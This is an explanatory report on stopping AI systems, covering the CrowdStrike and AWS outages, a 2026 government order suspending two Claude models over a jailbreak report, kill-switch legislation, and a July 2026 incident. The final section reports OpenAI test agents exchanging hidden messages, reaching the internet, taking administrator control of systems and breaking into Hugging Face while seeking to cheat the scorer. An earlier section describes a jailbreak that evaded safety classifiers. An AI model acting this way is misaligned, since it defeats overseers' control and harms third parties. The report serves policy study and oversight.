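CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and some customers stayed one or two versions behind to protect themselves against bad updates. But the small files went to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. The company has since promised to release these files in stages too, and to give customers more control over when they arrive.

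Withdrawing the file did not fix most computers that already had it. They crashed each time they started, often before they could download the correction. Someone then had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode, enter a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and delete the file. It took ten days to get about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

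*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The group recorded 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices, but its patient records system stayed up throughout. Restarting fixed most of the crashes, but staff had to repair 729 by hand, and the last command centre closed about 30 hours after the first reports. Those reports came at 1:30 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the executive on call. The early hour also helped, because few people were working and many of the servers that deliver patient records were idle.

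Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. They identified 239 failed services that dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most of the services they timed recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The researchers inferred this by scanning hospital systems from the internet, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed.

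Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal four days after most of its rivals, according to Fortune (2024). Its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). The repaired computers then had to synchronise their data. Delta said the system that matches crews to flights was the slowest to do this, and by then many crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. The airline's chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars over five days.

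Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care and banking bore 57% of the total, although they earn only 20% of these companies' revenue. Manufacturers, the largest group by revenue, lost $36 million in total. Parametrix sells insurance against outages and published its estimate while Delta was still recovering, so the figure is rough. The estimate also excludes smaller firms and companies outside the United States.

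Even so, it gives some idea of the cost of stopping. If a deliberate shutdown cost $5.4 billion and the alarm had a 10% chance of being true, the stopping rule would justify the shutdown only if it would avert more than $54 billion of harm when the alarm was true. Switching off an AI service would probably do less damage per user than the CrowdStrike outage did, because users' computers would still work and officials could warn hospitals first. But a dangerous model might have to stay off for months.

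### Fifteen hours at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and has the largest share of that market. Its oldest and busiest group of data centres is in northern Virginia. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, computers there could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services rely on.

Computers find one another through the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the way two copies of a program interacted. Three copies kept DynamoDB's addresses up to date, so that the failure of one would not matter. On the night of the outage, one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its list of addresses was current, but by the time it installed the list, a second copy had installed a newer one. The second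 copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left DynamoDB with no addresses.

Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted almost 12 more hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registration of many of them. Once the addresses were restored, it tried to register them all again, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished, and each failure added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts to fix it, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

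New servers then started faster than the network could receive their settings. Automatic health checks marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, so engineers switched off the automatic removal until the rest of the system had recovered. AWS also disabled the address program worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Computer scientists call a failure "metastable" if it continues after its original cause has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research that found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade. An official who orders a shutdown therefore can't assume that cancelling the order will restore the service immediately.

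An Amazon cloud computing outage disrupted Snapchat, the McDonald's app and Ring doorbells (OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, 2025). It also disrupted banks and the tax office in Britain. Parametrix estimated American companies' direct losses at $500–650 million, a figure quoted in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026).

### How dependence builds up unnoticed

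Some organisations that went down had no contract with AWS, but TechTarget reports that their software suppliers, payment processors or login services relied on the Virginia data centres. In CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals*, the computer scientist Craig Shue suggests that many customers did not know they depended on the service until it failed.

AWS had hidden dependencies of its own. Some users of its Redshift database could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the database send requests to the Virginia region. Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but received bad account data and locked out legitimate users.

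Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) places the responsibility on AWS's customers, who knew that a whole region could fail. Applications designed to run in several regions kept working, but most customers had probably decided that this design was not worth the money. That was a reasonable gamble, since 29 of the 116 cloud regions the institute studied had no problems in 2024. The argument applies only to organisations that knew they were exposed, however, and a shop whose payment processor relied on AWS's Virginia region never had the choice.

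People can also lose the ability to work without a system. When 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, staff had to write on paper. Its head of preparedness guessed that perhaps half of them had never really done so, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Laboratories normally phone in results when the computers are down, but they could not keep up with thousands of tests a day, so the hospitals needed runners to carry results on paper.

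AI may weaken skills that are harder to relearn than filling in a form. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

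### Dependence on AI models

A few companies supply most of the AI models that businesses use. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of AI models through their own software. Governments use the same suppliers. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a dollar or less. Such low prices make it easy to adopt a tool before considering how to work without it.

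These services have already had long outages. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. Engineers soon knew the cause, but they needed those same systems to remove the software, and full recovery took more than four hours. In June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's AI processors from the network, causing problems for most of a day. That November, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people at once, although competing companies run them.

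Users may resist losing a model even when a replacement is ready. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without notice. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to it as a companion. After a day of complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying users and later called the sudden removal a mistake.

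OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons and risked little by restoring it, so it might refuse to restore a model that was dangerous. But the reversal shows how quickly customers can press a company to undo a shutdown. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision despite further protests. Most people had been able to switch in their own time by then, and only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to the company.

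### Preparing for an AI shutdown

After a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the consulting firm Gartner advised companies to pay for minimum backup options immediately and to design their systems so they can switch suppliers at once. Companies first need an inventory of where they use AI, including inside products they buy. Forrester's *The AWS US-East Outage* recommends tracing which work relies on each supplier and questioning the supplier directly instead of trusting its published documentation.

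An organisation that keeps a second AI provider as a fallback may still lose both at once. The Cloudflare fault affected two rivals together, and a government worried about one model might also suspend similar ones. Uptime Institute asks whether the other cloud companies could handle the sudden demand if one failed, and the same question applies to AI. Another company's model may also respond differently to the same instructions, so a firm has to test it on real work beforehand.

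For some tasks the fallback will be people. Mass General Brigham has redesigned its paper forms with boxes that prompt doctors for the drug, dose and timing. It also trains staff to use computers that keep local copies of important records. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real fallbacks from those that exist only in a manual. With a real fallback, staff know when the AI must hand over control and who can switch it off. They have practised the change, and managers have watched them keep the work safe without AI. Rehearsals should also cover the restart, because AWS lacked a procedure for it. The company announced afterwards that it was building tests of that process.

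All this costs money, and Croy objected to Collingridge that nobody can work out how much of it to buy. Past outages now provide some figures. If a better fallback had halved Delta's loss, it would have saved $250 million. If such an outage happens once in ten years, the fallback would be worth up to $25 million a year to the airline. But Delta has no reason to count its passengers' wasted time in full, or the value to the public of being able to stop a dangerous system cheaply. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to spend too little on fallbacks.

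Governments can require organisations to spend money on preparing for outages. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to maintain tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. If hospitals and power companies had to do the same for AI, a regulator could order an AI system to be stopped on weaker evidence, because stopping it would do less harm. The rule could only require a basic level of service, since a firm that uses AI to do the work of hundreds of people can't keep that many people in reserve.

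Regulators also need to know which suppliers matter. In January 2025 the British Treasury gained the power to place important technology suppliers under financial regulators' supervision, but it had not used that power when AWS failed that October, according to Computer Weekly. The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*). From 2027 financial firms must also report in more detail on the suppliers they rely on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the first four, though a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026 (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*).

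## Shutdown by government order: two Claude models in June 2026 and the bills of that year

The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages were accidents, and everyone involved wanted the systems back quickly. In June 2026 the US government deliberately forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to take two of its Claude models out of use. Six weeks later two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the government a power designed specifically for ordering shutdowns.

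### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company rates as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking.

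Before the release, Anthropic, outside testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours looking for ways around these safeguards. The company also told American officials about the release several times, and they did not object, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. on 12 June they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the Anthropic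 source, and did not explain the threat.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

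On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return later on Amazon's and other cloud platforms.

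By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful to some users when it returned.

### How strong the evidence was

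David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

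Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but Amazon and the government could easily repeat its tests. If the results are right, they greatly weaken the case for the order. The stopping rule counts only the harm that a stop would prevent, which may be much less than the harm a system can do. Losing Fable would have made little difference to an attacker who could get the same help from eight other models.

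The government had a better argument for the order than the report itself. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and Amazon had got past part of them within days. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Assuming a 1% chance that someone would have found and misused one during the 19 days, the order was worthwhile if the misuse would have done more than 100 times as much harm as withdrawing the models. A successful attack on banks or a power grid might do that much harm, but the 1% is a guess, and a 19-day stop doesn't protect against a jailbreak found the following month.

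Stopping Fable was also less disruptive in June than it would have been a year later. The model had been out for only three days, so few organisations were likely to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available as a fallback. A milder step would have been to block every request related to cybersecurity and leave the rest of the model running. But that would have relied on Fable's classifiers to recognise those requests, and the jailbreak had just evaded them.

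Anthropic's strongest objection was that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. AI companies would resist such a rule for a similar reason that pilots already disregard a go-around rule, which would make them abandon too many safe landings.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

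- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but probably high on the third, because it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. The proposal does not set a score at which a model must be taken offline, so officials and companies could agree on a jailbreak's score and still disagree about a shutdown.

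### Export law as an off switch

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but says it depends on what exactly the government was controlling. The export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public notice or comment, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China.

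The rules fit the model weights best, since the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use Claude, so controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. American workplace law avoids a similar problem by letting essential staff stay to shut down a dangerous plant safely.

The government could instead have been controlling the models' output. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use would then make sense only if the safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

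The remaining possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, but regulators have not traditionally treated remote use of American software that way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to foreign remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its contents raised further doubts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also argues against a defense the department might offer, that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from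 the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

The order also came while Anthropic was in court challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk". The Pentagon had applied the label earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. His reaction does not show that the order was a punishment. Officials had a technical report from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success, they told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. But they had published no standard for such orders,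 so people outside the government had no good way to tell whether Anthropic's politics had affected the decision.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for review. Ten days later the government used its fastest and least accountable instrument, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company would now want to release a powerful model against the White House's wishes. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards.

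### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

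#### Who would need a switch

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expects these limits to spare ordinary businesses that use AI.

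The revenue test, read literally, would miss the newest models. Fable 5 did not exist in 2025, so it earned nothing that year, and the bill might not have covered it until January 2027. The test would also miss a powerful model that a company kept for its own use, however dangerous the model was. The secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and could use those updates to close these gaps.

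#### What would count as an incident

The secretary could order a shutdown only after deciding that one of four things had happened:

- An AI system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
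- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Deaths and damage are the easiest of these to verify, but much of the harm has happened by the time they occur. The loss-of-control test can catch a danger earlier, but it has no minimum severity. An office assistant that reorganised files nobody asked it to touch would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and so would an agent copying itself to another country. The bill leaves the secretary to distinguish between these cases.

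Rep. Ted Lieu's bill does not count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as an incident. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the event that prompted it. A lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out of it, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

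The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either. It is mainly about AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, but Amazon's researchers were testing Fable's safeguards, and the government feared what people might do with the model. If someone used a model that followed instructions to attack a power grid, the bill might not apply until the damage reached $100 million.

#### Steps short of a shutdown

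Companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is a long delay for an emergency power to depend on, given that Fable was withdrawn about a day after Amazon's first call.

When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider a graduated framework in which the response matches the severity and urgency of the risk. The bill's examples are slowing the model, limiting its access to computing, disabling one capability, suspending the model, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

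But these duties apply to the rules, and the secretary could consider a fallback and then not require one. The emergency power has a separate test, which requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident but does not mention the harm that stopping a model could cause. A secretary who ordered a model off while hospitals were relying on it might meet this test without considering what the hospitals would do next.

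The rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the department has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore have to build their switches before the standards are published.

#### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records, and the secretary must report the order to Congress. Investigators may need the preserved weights to run the model again and find out what went wrong.

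A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and if the secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Keeping the order in force during an appeal is reasonable if the danger is real, since the model could do harm before the court rules. If the alarm is false, users lose access to the model while the appeal is pending. The Fable episode lasted 19 days, and a court might take longer than that to decide.

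The Lieu–Moran bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. The internet emergency bill of 2010 was better on the first point, because its measures had a time limit. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, a company that had fixed the fault would have no defined test to pass, whereas Boeing knew what the 737 MAX needed before it could fly again.

Ordinary violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order carries fines of up to $20 million a day. The larger maximum adds up to $7.3 billion a year. That would ruin a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, but one that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could in principle pay the fine and keep the model running. The government would then have to ask a court to compel the company to comply.

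The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats have since chosen him as their caucus chair, which will give him more say over their priorities from January.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, proposed a much broader switch. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. It would also put a definition of superintelligence into law, apparently for the first time anywhere. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* lists more than ten supporters from several parties.

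Targeting data centres, unlike the American bill, would let officials act without the AI developer's help. They might need to if the developer was abroad, refused to cooperate or had lost control of its own systems. But a data centre may also run banking, health records and other services unrelated to the emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest matching the switch to the incident. Blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

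Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected it in September, saying that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

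This is a fair objection to a switch that only blocks British users, because an attacker abroad could still use the model against Britain. It is weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, where shutting it down could end the attack or at least deprive it of computing power. A British switch also cannot solve the problem that arose in June, when people in Britain lost Fable because of an order from Washington and their own government had no say in when it came back.

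On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government has turned down a power to stop AI systems but is seeking considerable power to examine them, which is closer to how regulators oversee aircraft between groundings.

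### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the off switch to the people using a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or operates critical infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output, and use a stop button to bring it to a safe state.

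The act's requirement for a safe state is a strength because it makes the supplier think about what happens after someone presses the stop button. The American bill has no equivalent. The act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. This partly addresses Perez's complaint that the act does not settle who may order a halt, but it leaves unsettled what evidence a halt requires and how a system may be restarted.

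Under the act, a trained overseer at a bank can quickly stop the bank's own credit-scoring system, but not the model behind it, which other customers continue to use. Withdrawing a whole model is a decision for a regulator, and Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

The AI Act has been law since August 2024. Its rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months because the technical standards were not ready.

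The three measures differ mainly in how much they stop and who decides:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | A government minister | The person overseeing the system |
| What stops | One company's AI system | A data centre or the AI systems in it | One high-risk system in use |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | An AI security or operational emergency | The overseer's judgement |
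| Position in 2026 | In a House committee | Rejected by the government | Part of EU law |

### Other bills in Congress

The main alternative in the House, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, concentrates on oversight of frontier AI. As introduced, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace state ones but wants them to set a minimum that states may exceed. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they are more protective, but no new bill text had appeared a week later. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he does not regard the off switch as enough.

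Representative Thomas Kean has his own kill switch bill, and the Senate has another, S. 5417. There is a good case for Congress to combine the approaches. The secretary would make better decisions about emergency orders if auditors had already examined the model, and auditors would have more influence if companies knew that a serious finding could lead to a shutdown.

### Who should hold the power

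The incidents of summer 2026 made many Americans receptive to such laws. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. They warn that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

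Their concern applies to the loss-of-control test in particular. Almost any AI agent will at some point do something its developer did not intend, so a hostile secretary could find an incident at nearly any large AI company. Consulting two other members of the same administration would be a weak check, so the power could be abused in the same way as internet shutdowns.

Other critics worry that someone else might get hold of the switch. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen argue that a kill switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A mechanism that can stop a system used by hospitals and power companies is an attractive target for a hostile state, as the safety controllers in a petrochemical plant were for the makers of Triton.

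This is less worrying than it sounds because the bill requires each company to be able to stop its own system, and officials would send an order instead of pressing a button themselves. AI companies already have this ability, as Anthropic showed in June, so the attackers' target exists with or without the law. A forged order may be the greater danger, since a company facing a fine of $20 million a day has a strong incentive to obey quickly. The department could reduce that risk by confirming every order through a second channel, and companies could require two people to approve a full shutdown.

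DW notes that the act would still depend on profit-driven firms to report incidents and carry out the stop. The audit after each order helps ensure that firms carry out the stop, but it does little to make them report incidents. If a company hides an incident, the secretary has no reason to issue an order. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

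A strong reply from supporters of legislation is that the government has already used an off switch without it. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted way to assess a model or choose a proportionate remedy. The commentary proposes a permanent agency to review AI security, with its own emergency powers and protection against capture by industry.

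Anthropic also takes this side of the argument. Two days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted the government to be able to block a model that such tests found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but it has kept to this position since the government ordered the shutdown of two of its models.

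The reply supports having a law more than it supports this bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend only the Homeland Security Act and would leave export controls as they are. A future administration could avoid the act's consultation and reporting duties by sending another letter from the Commerce Department. The internet bill of 2010 had the same weakness. If Congress wants to end improvised shutdowns, it also has to state when the government may use export law against a model that people reach over the internet.

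A better bill could also use time limits to deal with uncertain evidence. If a shutdown order expired after a week unless independent testers confirmed the danger, officials could act on a weak warning, because a false alarm would keep the model offline for a week at most. In June, Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review Amazon's report and agree on a fix. Testers could work faster if they already knew the model and had access to it, so the emergency power would depend on inspections that began before the model's release.

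## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

When the government acted against Fable and Mythos in June, it knew which models it wanted to stop and which company could stop them. A month later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and for several days neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, which owned the agents, knew where they came from.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which each agent has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. It meant the agents to work alone, without internet access, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that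 roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly assumed that it would check how they had obtained their answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

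### What each company knew, and when

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
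| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder early that week |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
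| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and announced it the next day |

The agents kept running for eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI found them only because they had also attacked its own systems, which set off the alert on 19 July. Without that attack, the search might have taken longer.

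Even then, OpenAI did not immediately link its investigation to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this exchange was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

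### Why the earlier alerts did not lead to a stop

OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time. On 27 June the on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board, but they did not think they needed to stop the test. A hacking alert is easy to explain away during a hacking test, much as the staff at La Porte blamed water in the pipes for their pressure alarms. No customer depended on the test, so stopping it would have caused little more than a delay. Under the stopping rule, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified that delay.

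OpenAI's staff had a second chance on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken control of the software store. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The agents found new routes within about a day. They still faced impossible tasks, and their training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions. A sound check before the restart would have covered the agents' behaviour as well as the known security flaws.

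Accounts of that episode differ. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), based on a presentation by OpenAI executives, reports that the company discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that rebuilding the store wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Perez's question of whose knowledge counts was therefore a practical problem within a single company.

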